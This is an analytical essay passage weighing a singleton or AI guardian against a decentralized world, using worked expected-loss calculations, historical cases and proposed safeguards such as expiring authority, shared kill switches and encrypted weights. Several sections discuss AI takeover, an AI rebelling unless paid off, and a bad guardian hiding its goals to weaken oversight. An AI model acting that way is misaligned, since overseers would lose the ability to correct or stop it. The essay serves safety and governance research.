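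The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) was the only European war to match the death tolls of the worst wars in Chinese history, according to Ko and colleagues. It began as a revolt in Bohemia, within the loose federation of the Holy Roman Empire. Denmark, Sweden, France and Spain joined, partly to stop a rival from becoming too strong. Intervention by neighbours, which is supposed to be one of the ways a divided world corrects bad governments, prolonged a war that might otherwise have ended years earlier. Parts of Germany lost more than half their people.

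A unified state can also protect people against local disasters. During a severe drought in northern China in 1743 and 1744, Qing officials brought in grain from elsewhere and fed more than a million people, and comparatively few starved. Suppose ten provinces each have an independent one in ten chance of a bad harvest every year. A province falls 30 percent short of its needs after a bad harvest and has 10 percent to spare after a normal one. Without trade or aid, at least one province runs short in 65 percent of years. If the government can move grain freely, there is too little only when three or more provinces have bad harvests in the same year, about 7 percent of the time.

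Independent states can achieve much of this through trade. Dutch cities, for example, bought grain from the Baltic for centuries. But governments often ban exports when food is scarce, just when their neighbours need it. A central government can stop its provinces from imposing such bans on each other.

Protection of this kind lasts only while the government remains capable. The Qing government provided effective central relief in the eighteenth century, but by the time a great drought struck northern China in 1876, its granaries had run down and it had little money. When central relief failed, the victims had no second system to fall back on, and around 10 million people died.

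### How far the comparison reaches

No historical empire was a singleton. Rome had Parthia and later Persia on its border. China had nomads to the north, kingdoms such as Korea and Vietnam, and trading partners across the sea. Neighbours sometimes conquered empires, as the Mongols and Manchus conquered China, but they also gave them a chance to recover. People could flee abroad, as many Ming loyalists did after 1644. Maize and sweet potatoes, brought from the Americas on foreign ships, later helped feed China's growing population.

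No emperor had an AI administrator either, and one would probably have made some failures less severe. Meng and colleagues blame the inflexible quotas partly on a weak state that could not gather and act on information quickly. A good AI system could have lowered a quota as soon as the harvest failed. But weak administration also protected people from bad orders. An AI that tracked every ship could have enforced the Ming trade ban completely, and nobody could have bribed it.

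The deaths in the table are rough estimates.

| Disaster | Political order | Deaths | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warring States period, 475–221 BC | Divided | Unknown | One state conquered the others |
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–1648 | Divided | More than 5 million | The exhausted powers negotiated a peace |
| Fall of the Ming dynasty, seventeenth century | Unified, then collapsing | More than 5 million | Manchu conquerors reunited China |
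| Qing coastal evacuation, from 1661 | Mostly unified | Unknown | The government took Taiwan and let people return |
| Great Leap famine, 1959–1961 | Unified | 16.5 to 45 million | The government changed its policies and imported grain |

This comparison moderately supports the claim that concentrated power makes disasters rarer but larger. Europe fought more wars, but China had more of the deadliest ones. As with the two orders in the worked example, neither region did better at every level of damage. China also had more people and more dangerous neighbours, which weakens the evidence.

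The record does not support the further claim that a central authority's failures are permanent or worse than extinction. None of these disasters came close to killing 15 percent of the world's population, and China recovered from every one. If a singleton failed only as badly as these empires, its failures would be recoverable, with a loss of perhaps 0.02. Its expected loss in the worked example would then be 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, far below the decentralized world's 0.024. Even if each failure were ten times as bad, the singleton's expected loss would still be lower.

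If the history of empires is a direct guide, it should therefore make a singleton less frightening. The case against a singleton depends on its differences from Rome and China. It would have no neighbours, its control might not weaken with distance, and its officials might never disobey.

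## Working out the comparison over time and under uncertainty

The worked example uses only illustrative numbers and covers a single century. A decentralized world has to survive the same dangers in every century, while a singleton's greatest danger may come only once, when people set it up. Comparing the two over a longer period could therefore reverse the result.

### One large risk or many small ones

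The decentralized world still has a 2 percent chance per century of an unrecoverable catastrophe, with a loss of 1. (The calculation leaves out recoverable disasters.) The singleton has a 5 percent chance of going permanently wrong at the start and is safe forever if it doesn't.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes the risk in a single period from the cumulative risk, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over many periods. If the risk per century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is

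1 − (1 − r)^N

The singleton's expected loss stays at 0.05 × L, where L is the loss if it fails. The two orders are equally risky when

1 − 0.98^N = 0.05 × L

N = ln(1 − 0.05L) / ln 0.98

If L is 1.5, N is ln 0.925 / ln 0.98, or about 3.9, so the decentralized world becomes the worse option after about 4 centuries. If L is 11, as it was for mass suffering when suffering counted ten times, this takes about 40 centuries. If L is 20 or more, it never happens, because the singleton's 5 percent chance of losing 20 is already an expected loss of 1, and a decentralized world, which can lose its future only once, cannot have an expected loss above 1.

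| Centuries | Decentralized world's expected loss | Singleton is the lesser risk if its failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.183 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 0.554 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 0.867 | 17.3 |
| No limit | 1 | 20 |

This treats extinction as equally bad whether it happens in the first century or the fortieth. That is nearly right if a good future would last a billion years, because 4,000 years is a tiny part of it. If a good future would last only 10,000 years, extinction after 4,000 would destroy 60 percent of it.

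The singleton does well over long periods because the example assumes it will be very safe if it succeeds. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* includes a simple model in which a constant risk r per century makes the expected future worth (1 − r)/r centuries. At 2 percent, that is 49 of the ten million centuries in a billion years. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a decentralized world would need a risk below about 1 in 14 million per century. The example assumes the singleton has a 95 percent chance of being this safe.

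### Whether the danger will pass

The "time of perils" hypothesis, which people often attribute to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the decentralized world's risk starts at 2 percent per century and halves every century. The total over all time is about 4 percent, or 0.04, which is less than the singleton's expected loss of 0.075. The decentralized world therefore remains the better choice however long the comparison runs, and would even if a failed singleton were only as bad as extinction.

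At a loss of 1.5, the decentralized world stays ahead of the singleton forever only if its risk falls by at least 26 percent each century. If the risk falls by 10 percent each century, it totals about 18 percent, and the singleton does better.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that long-term survival is possible only if the risks of all future periods add up to a finite total. A constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe inevitable. This also applies to a singleton that stops all technological progress while some danger remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924 again and again. Each replay might begin more safely than today, but with enough replays, one would presumably end in disaster.

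They also give an economic reason to expect risk to fall. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so they are willing to give up more for safety. New technology may raise the risk at first, but spending on safety can later bring it down. But in their model a single planner makes this choice for everyone, and a decentralized world has no such planner. Thorstad points out, about an earlier version of the argument, that safety is a global public good and each country would rather let others pay for it.

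Thorstad also doubts that greater wisdom or unity would make enough difference. China has about 17 percent of the world's population and the United States about 4 percent, so a world government would protect only about 6 times as many people as China's government does and about 24 times as many as the American one. He thinks that even if a government cared twenty times as much about preventing extinction, the increase would be far too small. Jebari and Adler reply that unity would work mainly by removing wars and arms races, and much less by making governments care more.

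If they are right, it matters what kind of unity lowers the risk. A union of independent states could count as a success for the decentralized world. But if the risk falls because a world state takes over, that isn't a success for the decentralized world, and the comparison has to include the chance that this state goes bad. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting one agency in charge, which is the argument for a protective singleton.

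The comparison also depends on how long safety takes to arrive. The political scientist Alexander Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within about 200 years. At a risk of 2 percent a century, the decentralized world would have lost an expected 4 percent of its future by then. If safety took a thousand years, the expected loss would be 18 percent. Ord estimates the risk this century at one in six, and Jebari and Adler calculate that if it stayed constant, the cumulative risk would reach 84 percent over a thousand years. At that rate, the decentralized world would become the worse bet within five centuries, even if a failed singleton had a loss of 11.

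### When nobody knows the rate

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, begins with a well-known British review of climate economics that assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* finds the century figure plausible but the 10,000-year figure much too low.

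One reason is that some dangers don't recur. Humanity may face the danger of creating superintelligence only once, whereas the danger of nuclear war continues as long as the weapons exist. If a one-time danger made up half of the decentralized world's 2 percent risk in the first century, the risk would fall to 1 percent in each later century. With a singleton loss of 1.5, the decentralized world would then become the worse bet after about 7 centuries instead of 4.

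Another reason is that nobody knows the true rate. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that when the right interest rate is uncertain, we should discount the far future at the lowest possible one. The same holds for risk, as it did for the duration of a tyranny. If the decentralized world's risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or 0.02 percent a century, its chance of surviving 100 centuries is about 56 percent, while the average of the two rates would give only 36 percent.

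This uncertainty delays the reversal from 4 centuries to about 8 if a singleton's failure causes a loss of 1.5, and from 40 centuries to about 530 if it causes a loss of 11. If the lower rate were zero, the decentralized world's expected loss could never exceed 0.5, and that world would always be better than any singleton whose failure caused a loss of 10 or more.

### A singleton that can still go wrong

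A singleton that survives its founding could still be captured later, or its values could drift. Suppose it has a further 1 in 10,000 chance each year of going permanently wrong, with a loss of 1.5. That is the yearly risk in Hanson's example of collective suicide. Under this assumption, the singleton is the greater risk for the first 20 centuries or so, because the decentralized world's accumulating risk takes that long to outweigh the singleton's initial 5 percent. The singleton is then the lesser risk until about the fiftieth century. After that it is permanently the greater risk, because almost every such singleton eventually becomes a dystopia with a loss of 1.5, while the decentralized world's failures end in extinction with a loss of 1.

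If both orders are certain to fail eventually, the comparison over a very long future depends mostly on which failure is worse. A singleton must become safer with age, like a decentralized world, to keep its advantage.

A good singleton might also fail to prevent every outside danger. Thorstad calls neglecting such "background risk" a common mistake. In one estimate, a large programme against engineered diseases would save years of life for between $0.125 and $5 each. When he includes a 20 percent risk per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, because other catastrophes would prevent many of the future lives counted as saved. If a good singleton still had a 1 percent chance per century of extinction from outside dangers, it would need about 8 centuries, rather than 4, to become the lesser risk.

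### Decentralized failures worse than extinction

The expected loss of the decentralized world stops at 1 only if extinction is its worst failure. A conflict between AI systems could be far worse. Suppose one in ten of the decentralized world's unrecoverable failures has a loss of 11 and the rest have a loss of 1. The average is then 2, and the formula becomes

2 × (1 − 0.98^N) = 0.05 × L

If the singleton's failure causes a loss of 11, the decentralized world becomes the worse choice after about 16 centuries instead of 40. If the loss is 20, this happens after about 34 centuries instead of never. The decentralized world remains the better choice forever only if the loss is 40 or more, and this threshold would rise if the decentralized world's worst failures were worse or more common.

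A moral view that gives extra weight to suffering has to do so under both a singleton and a decentralized world. Someone who raises the loss assigned to a failed singleton from 1.5 to 11 because of suffering should also ask which failures of a decentralized world involve mass suffering.

### Which changes reverse the result

The table compares the two orders over ten centuries, changing one input at a time. The singleton starts as the lesser risk if its loss is 1.5 (0.075 against 0.183 for the decentralized world), but as the greater risk if its loss is 11 (0.55 against 0.183).

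| Input | Starting value | What reverses the result if L is 1.5 | What reverses it if L is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the comparison | 10 centuries | Less than about 4 | More than about 40 |
| Loss from a failed singleton | 1.5 or 11 | More than 3.7 | Less than 3.7 |
| Singleton's chance of failing at the start | 5% | More than 12% | Less than 1.7% |
| Share of singleton failures that people undo | None | Nothing | More than 67% |
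| Singleton's later chance of going bad | None | More than about 1 in 13,000 a year | Nothing |
| Decentralized world's unrecoverable risk | 2% a century | Less than 0.8% | More than 7.7% |
| Trend in that risk | Constant | A fall of 24% or more each century | A rise of 28% or more each century |
| Average loss from its unrecoverable failures | 1 | Less than 0.4 | More than 3 |

The unrecoverable share matters less here than it did over one century. If a catastrophe occurs in one century out of five, a risk of 0.8 percent means an unrecoverable share of about 4 percent, just below the defensible range of 5 to 60 percent. With a loss of 1.5, no share in that range would make the decentralized world the lesser risk over a thousand years if the risk stayed constant. With a loss of 11, the result reverses at a share of about 38 percent, well within the range.

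Small changes can also reverse the result in combination. The singleton still has the lower expected loss if the loss from its failure is 2 instead of 1.5, or if the decentralized world's risk is 1 percent a century instead of 2. If both are true, the decentralized world's expected loss is slightly lower, at 0.096 against 0.10.

### Attitudes to risk

So far, the comparison has used expected value, which treats a 5 percent chance of losing 20 as being as bad as a certain loss of 1. Many people would rather avoid the worst outcome, even if that lowers the average. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of someone who may reasonably prefer 30 extra years of healthy life for certain to an even chance of 100 years or none, although the gamble averages 50 years.

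The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for such preferences by giving more weight to worse outcomes. As *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* explains, a risk-averse person judges that securing a good worst outcome matters more than securing a good best one. In a simple version, the person raises the probability of avoiding failure to some power k before using it. A chance p of failure then counts as

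1 − (1 − p)^k

With k = 1, this is expected value. With k = 2, the singleton's 5 percent counts as 9.75 percent, and the decentralized world's 18.3 percent over ten centuries counts as 33.2 percent. The singleton is then the lesser risk only if its failure is less than 3.4 times as bad as the decentralized world's, compared with 3.7 times when k = 1. Even with k = 10, which is extremely cautious, the limit falls only to about 2.2. Moderate caution makes little difference because it also raises the weight of the decentralized world's failure.

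As k grows without limit, the rule ranks options by their worst case alone. If extinction is the worst that can happen in a decentralized world, that world then ranks above any singleton whose failure would be worse than extinction, however unlikely that failure is. But a decentralized world with a 2 percent chance of extinction also ranks no higher than one that is certain to die out, because the worst case is the same. If a decentralized world can also fail in ways worse than extinction, certain extinction ranks above both that world and the singleton.

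Pettigrew shows that a much milder rule can lead to a similar conclusion. In his model, the chance of a billion years of great happiness is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a billion years of misery is 1 in 10 million. Expected value strongly favours preventing extinction. With k = 2, the weight of the happy future falls to 1 in 10 billion, and the weight of the miserable one roughly doubles to 1 in 5 million. Hastening a painless extinction then looks better than trying to prevent it. Pettigrew acknowledges that many people will conclude that one of the assumptions is wrong, but he doesn't say which.

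One argument for caution is that a choice between world orders affects everybody, and most people are risk-averse. Buchak thinks we should be cautious by default when we choose for others. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* doubts that this helps with the distant future, because nobody has found a suitable way to combine people's attitudes to risk when the choice also affects how many people will exist. A world authority would affect both how many people exist in the future and who they are.

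### Uncertainty between moral views

Someone unsure which moral view is right could average the losses, weighting each view by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose a person gives a 90 percent probability to a view on which a failed singleton has a loss of 1.5, and 10 percent to a view on which the loss is 11. The average is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.45. The decentralized world then becomes the worse choice after about 6.5 centuries, which is much closer to the time for a loss of 1.5 than to the time for a loss of 11.

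The method works badly when one view allows enormous losses. On the view that creating miserable people is bad but creating happy people is not good, 10,000 generations of slightly miserable lives would have a loss of about 1,000. A person with 1 percent confidence in this view and 99 percent in the first view gets an average loss of about 11.5. That is enough to make the decentralized world the lesser risk over ten centuries, even though the person thinks the view that decides the result is almost certainly wrong.

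Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* how hard it is to escape this problem. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 0.999 probability of giving ten years, then for one with a slightly lower probability of giving a hundred years, and so on. Each trade seems sensible, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any extra life is less than 1 in 10²¹.

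A theory is "reckless" if it would give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast enough, and "timid" if no gain, however large, could justify some tiny increase in risk. Any theory must be reckless or timid unless it allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

The same choice arises with losses. A negatively reckless person would accept a certainty of centuries of misery to avoid a one in a trillion chance of a sufficiently large dystopia. A negatively timid person would sometimes reject a deal that made a dystopia far smaller but slightly more likely. For someone who maximizes expected value, this timidity requires a limit on how bad things can get, but Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of suffering become less bad as they add up. They also argue that anyone who handles moral uncertainty with expected utility, and has any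 confidence in a reckless view, must act recklessly.

Averaging losses on a scale where extinction is always 1 gives great influence to any view on which extinction matters little compared with suffering. Other ways of handling moral uncertainty avoid this. One is to give every view the same distance between its best and worst outcomes. In the example with the loss of 1,000, a failed singleton is then about 1.5 times as bad as extinction on average, and the singleton is again the lesser risk over ten centuries. This method stops an extreme view from dominating the average, but a view no longer gets more influence when the stakes are higher according to it, which its supporters will think unfair.

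Enormous possible losses make the expected loss hard to calculate, even for someone who holds a single moral view. Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* compares how quickly probabilities fall with how quickly damages rise. Suppose a loss of 1 has a 5 percent chance, and each loss ten times as large is a twentieth as likely as the one before. The expected losses are 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, which add up to 0.1. If each larger loss is instead a fifth as likely as the one before, the expected losses are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Nobody can tell which pattern applies to disasters that have never happened.

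This is a good objection to letting the most extreme cases settle the choice. Both orders have some chance of astronomical suffering, so the result would depend on which of two tiny chances is greater. The objection is weaker against the main comparison, because 5 percent and 2 percent a century are not tiny chances.

### The value of waiting

Thorstad also warns that cumulative risk is often beyond the control of people alive today. We can reduce the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but later generations will make their own choices. Our choice is therefore between founding a singleton now and leaving the question open. A decentralized world can still form a singleton later, but a singleton might never allow a return to independent powers.

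Waiting a century costs a 2 percent chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe. If people then found a singleton with a chance f of failure and a loss of 1.5, the total expected loss is

0.02 + 0.98 × 1.5 × f

This is less than 0.075 if f is below about 3.7 percent, so waiting is worthwhile if a century of research and experience lowers the singleton's chance of failure from 5 percent to below that level. If the loss from its failure is 11, almost any improvement is enough, since f only has to fall below 4.9 percent.

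The best delay depends on how quickly people learn. The table shows the total expected loss if the singleton's chance of failure halves with each century of waiting.

| Centuries waited | Total if a failed singleton costs 1.5 | Total if it costs 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.075 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.290 |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.124 |
| 4 | 0.082 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.112 |

It is best to wait one century if the loss from failure is 1.5 and four centuries if it is 11. After that point in each case, the danger of waiting outweighs the remaining benefit.

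Waiting can be worthwhile even if singletons never become safer, because people may find out that they don't need one. Suppose that after a century they learn whether the decentralized world's risk will drop to zero or stay at 2 percent forever, and they found a singleton only if it will stay at 2 percent. If the two outcomes are equally likely, waiting has an expected loss of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.075, or about 0.057, compared with 0.075 for founding a singleton now. With these figures, waiting is better if the chance that the risk will drop to zero is above about 25 percent.

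People's values may also change. Beltratti (1998) discusses decisions about preserving nature when future generations may want different things. Over a few decades, people in industrial countries have come to value clean air and rain forests much more, but they cannot enjoy a forest that was destroyed before they valued it. Future generations might likewise care more about independence than we do, or about some kind of suffering that we overlook. They could act on either concern in a decentralized world, but perhaps not under a singleton that had settled the question for them.

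The calculation assumes that people can choose freely at the end of the delay. But by then one country might have conquered the others, or automated companies might be too strong to control. Bostrom has also argued that protecting against some dangerous inventions would require worldwide surveillance before anyone made them, so people could not wait for the danger to appear. If waiting a century also brought a 5 percent chance of losing any good choice, with a loss of 1, the total expected loss from waiting would be about 7 percent. With a singleton loss of 1.5, people would then have almost no reason to wait, even if a century of work could make the singleton nearly perfect.

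## Arrangements that would make failure less severe

People who can't wait, or decide not to, can still influence how bad a failure would be. Halving the loss from a failed singleton lowers the expected loss as much as halving its chance of failure, and it doesn't require anyone to predict exactly how the guardian will go wrong. Anthropic takes a similar view of the transition to advanced AI in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its AI model to behave. The company writes that humanity need not get everything right but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes".

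### A world government nobody planned

Safeguards would matter most if a singleton arose before anyone had agreed on its design. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes such a case, in which the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes a de facto world government. The project has to decide whom its AI obeys, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. With superintelligence, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. It would then give power back only if it chose to. A private company is the least likely kind of project to get this far, because its government could take it over.

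Forethought tentatively concludes that the project should belong to governments, preferably a coalition of democracies, and that its rules should be explicitly interim. It also suggests giving countries outside the coalition large benefits and credible promises that nobody will violate their sovereignty, since they might otherwise steal the technology, cut corners on safety or attack. Forethought claims only that the risk of an unplanned world government is a reason to favour these features, and leaves open whether they are best overall.

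### Authority that expires

A time limit helps most against honest mistakes, such as too much caution or values frozen too early. Forethought expects that people will design a much better world government after some years of thought, with help from AGI. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would replace the interim rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

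The model for this treaty is Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite communications network. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, explain that the interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes in return for a promise to negotiate definitive agreements later. The United States tried to prolong the interim phase as long as possible, but the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40 percent and transferred management away from an American company.

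In this case, a dominant power gave up control as promised. But everyone had expected the American technical lead to shrink, and MacAskill and Hadshar note that the United States might be less willing to make such a deal if its dominance were growing. A singleton's dominance would probably grow, and nobody could force it to keep its promise.

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011) proposes an "AI Nanny" that would be moderately smarter than people and have access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would have to hand over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, so even a handover on schedule would leave humanity with a stronger guardian. Until then, the Nanny would also have to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. A more intelligent AI is an obvious example, so the Nanny would have to decide when to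 stop preventing its successor and start preparing for it.

Goertzel would also instruct the Nanny to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. He admits that it could misunderstand this instruction too, and recommends getting to know the system before giving it much power. *Narrow AI Nanny* argues that Goertzel's Nanny would be hard to control, and proposes a temporary guardian made from narrow AI, which can do only particular tasks. This would make the machine less likely to rebel, but whoever ran it would still control a global surveillance system.

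A time limit would help when the guardian fails through an honest mistake, but a captured guardian would probably ignore it. Suppose a third of the singleton's failures in the worked example are honest mistakes, and the guardian steps down on time in those cases. If the loss from each of these failures falls from 1.5 to 0.02 and the loss from each of the others stays at 1.5, the average loss per failure falls to about 1.

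### Several governments with keys

Dividing control among governments is meant mainly to guard against capture. If one government becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Forethought's proposed project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. But major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

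The founders would also have physical means of stopping a takeover. Each would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

These protections could fail if the allies depended too much on the United States to oppose it, or if a majority of governments became authoritarian together. Encryption protects the weights only until they are decrypted, and whoever controls the computers running the system might then be able to copy them. Forethought also worries that bureaucracy could make the project incompetent or let a competitor overtake it.

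Forethought prefers democracies partly because of a survey in 24 countries, in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. It also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while including all 8 billion people would multiply it by only about another ten to a hundred. This is a good argument against a dictator, but a hundred million people in similar countries may share moral blind spots.

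Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because a country could otherwise gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But these shares could become very unfair as populations changed, and the countries that benefited would have little reason to revise them.

### Different societies under one guardian

Bostrom's "internal ecology" of different societies under a singleton's protection would mainly make stagnation and frozen values less severe. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* describes a fictional version from Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*. People live in communities modelled on, for example, a medieval village, and "tech locks" keep each community at its chosen level of technology. The locks prevent neighbours from overwhelming the village, but whoever controlled the locks could decide what every community was able to do.

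Leaving the societies completely alone would be dangerous as well. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) describes a superintelligence that gives every living person a planet or galaxy and imposes no further rules. Some of the owners would enjoy hurting others. If they made 1 percent of all lives miserable, the loss would be 0.02, or 0.11 if suffering counted ten times as much as happiness.

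A ban on torture and a right to leave would prevent much of this harm. But to enforce them, the guardian would need the power to look into every society and overrule its government, and a bad guardian could abuse that power.

### A reserve outside the guardian

A reserve that did not depend on the guardian would make a collapse less severe. It could consist of trained people, factories, food, records and an older AI system. If one collapse in five would otherwise be unrecoverable, a reserve that enabled humanity to recover in half of those cases would lower the average loss from about 0.22 to about 0.12.

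The reserve would be little use if it shared the guardian's flaws. A copy of the same AI might fail for the same reason, and officials from the same academy might make the same mistakes. A reserve that used different technology would be less likely to share those flaws, but it would probably be less capable.

Replacing a guardian that has turned bad but still works is much harder than restarting one that has collapsed. A reserve strong enough to replace a bad guardian could also overthrow a good one, while a weaker reserve could only wait for a tyranny to fall. The guardian would also have a reason to take over the reserve while it still could.

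### Avoiding the worst outcomes first

Gloor argues that preventing the worst outcomes may be easier than reaching the best. A nearly ideal future requires the right people to choose the right values and describe them correctly to a machine, whereas many imperfect designs might avoid mass suffering. He suggests giving an AI a simple backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. The difficulties are agreeing on the check and making sure the backup starts when it should.

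Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, recommends keeping an AI's design far from any design that could produce a fate worse than death. A machine with a complete description of human values also has a description of what people would hate most. If an error reversed the sign of the machine's goal, as happened with an OpenAI language model, it might try to create that outcome.

The designers could try a decoy, telling the AI that the worst possible event is for somebody to write a certain meaningless string on paper, so that a reversed AI would fill the universe with harmless paper. Yudkowsky thinks this particular decoy would fail, because the AI would realize that nobody had any reason to write the string except that its own goals mentioned it, and would leave the decoy out of its successor. He prefers a limited AI that carries out specific tasks and never learns which outcomes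 people consider worse than death. However, this AI couldn't tell that a torture state was worse than extinction, so people would have to make any choice between those risks themselves.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI would prefer a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its goals were bad, people might be able to pay it not to rebel. If it valued control of the world only twice as much as a payment it was 99 percent sure to receive, it would rebel only with a chance of success above about 50 percent. Forethought accepts that this won't work on an AI that is almost certain to win, as an established singleton would be. The training could still help while people are deciding whether to hand over power.

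Modest goals may also be dangerous, because they leave an AI with resources to spare. Gloor points out that an AI designed to make as many paper clips as possible has few resources left for anything else, while one designed only to protect a single paper clip could use vast resources on simulations or other calculations that might contain suffering minds. A backup goal therefore needs to limit what the AI does with its spare resources. A guardian whose only goal was to prevent suffering would be dangerous too, because it might conclude that an empty world was safest.

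### What reversibility costs

Any power to overrule a bad guardian can also be used against a good one. If nine governments can vote to stop a guardian, they have to decide how many votes are needed. Suppose each government has a 70 percent chance of voting to stop a bad guardian, and a 10 percent chance of voting to stop a good one because of error, bribery or ambition.

| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a good guardian | Chance of failing to stop a bad one |
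|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | Less than 0.01% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 6 | Less than 0.01% | 27% |

Requiring three or four votes works well here because the governments judge independently. If a bad guardian had a 20 percent chance of deceiving all nine at once, the chance of failing to stop it would be at least 20 percent under any voting rule.

A safeguard can also slow a good guardian down in an emergency. Suppose a safeguard in the worked example halves the loss from a guardian that goes bad, but raises from 1 to 3 percent the chance that a good guardian fails to stop an extinction.

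| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The guardian goes bad | 5% × 1.5 = 0.075 | 5% × 0.75 = 0.0375 |
| A good guardian fails to stop an extinction | 1% × 1 = 0.01 | 3% × 1 = 0.03 |
| Expected loss | 0.085 | 0.0675 |

The safeguard is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an unstopped extinction by less than 3.75 percentage points. If a bad guardian would cause a loss of 11, the limit is 27.5 points. If it would cause only comfortable stagnation, a loss of 0.3, the limit is 0.75 points. Reversibility therefore matters far more to someone who fears mass suffering than to someone who fears stagnation.

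If the safeguard allows an extra 0.4 percent risk of extinction every century, its total harm exceeds its benefit after about ten centuries. Founders might therefore want strong safeguards at first and weaker ones once the guardian had proved trustworthy, but a bad guardian that had hidden its goals would ask for the same arrangement.

### Refuges and reserves in a divided world

In a decentralized world, people can prepare for its failures without anyone's permission. In the three-stage model of extinction, refuges and reserves lower the chance that a global catastrophe kills the last survivors. They also make rebuilding easier.

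A refuge would need perhaps several hundred people, with food, tools and a way to start farming again. It would also need to be closed before anybody knew of the danger, since a disease that spread undetected for months could arrive with the last person to enter. Crews could take turns living there, with each new crew quarantined for longer than any likely incubation period. Even this might not help against mirror bacteria, because the survivors might never be able to leave safely.

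Suppose half of the decentralized world's 2 percent risk per century comes from takeovers, where refuges would not help, and refuges would save humanity in 60 percent of the other cases. Refuges would then lower the risk to 1.4 percent per century and the expected loss over ten centuries from 0.183 to about 0.13. The singleton would be the lesser risk only if the loss from its failure were below 2.6, instead of 3.7.

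Food reserves mostly give a country time to adapt. If harvests meet 60 percent of its needs for three years, it is short of 1.2 years' food, and a four-month reserve covers little more than a quarter of that. The reserve might last long enough for the country to ration what is left, slaughter livestock that eat grain, and start producing food in factories. Governments would have to fill the stores in good years, when voters might see them as a waste of money.

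Copies of seeds and knowledge cost much less. In 2015, researchers who had lost access to their seed bank near Aleppo during the Syrian war began taking duplicates from the vault in Svalbard, Norway, to grow new stocks elsewhere. A library for survivors would need printed instructions that people could follow without electricity or specialists. Its curators would also have to decide whether to leave out knowledge that could help a new civilization build the same weapons.

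Refuges can make a catastrophe more likely if leaders who expect to survive a war become more willing to start one. Having many refuges, open to ordinary people and run by different countries, would reduce this danger and make it less likely that one disease or one attacker could destroy them all.

### Rules for the few unrecoverable dangers

No refuge helps against every danger, so independent countries also need to agree on what nobody may do. They can keep different laws on nearly everything else. Under Forethought's draft treaty, for example, member countries could train an AI with more than 10²⁷ calculations only with the project's approval and under its inspection. Countries outside the project that broke the limit would lose access to AI-related trade. The limit would have to change as better methods made smaller training runs more dangerous.

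Ćirković wants people to find such dangers before they become urgent. He criticizes Bostrom for treating invention as drawing balls from an urn, and proposes a map of possible technologies that shows which ones lead to others. Ćirković thinks policymakers could work with a simplified map, just as a mechanic can repair a car without knowing every detail of it. They could then restrict a few lines of research without watching everybody.

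He answers the objection that technology may be too complex to map by noting that people have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. Such mistakes are a reason to try, but they don't show that mapping would reveal the dangers in time. The map could also help the people it was meant to stop, so its makers might have to keep its most useful parts secret.

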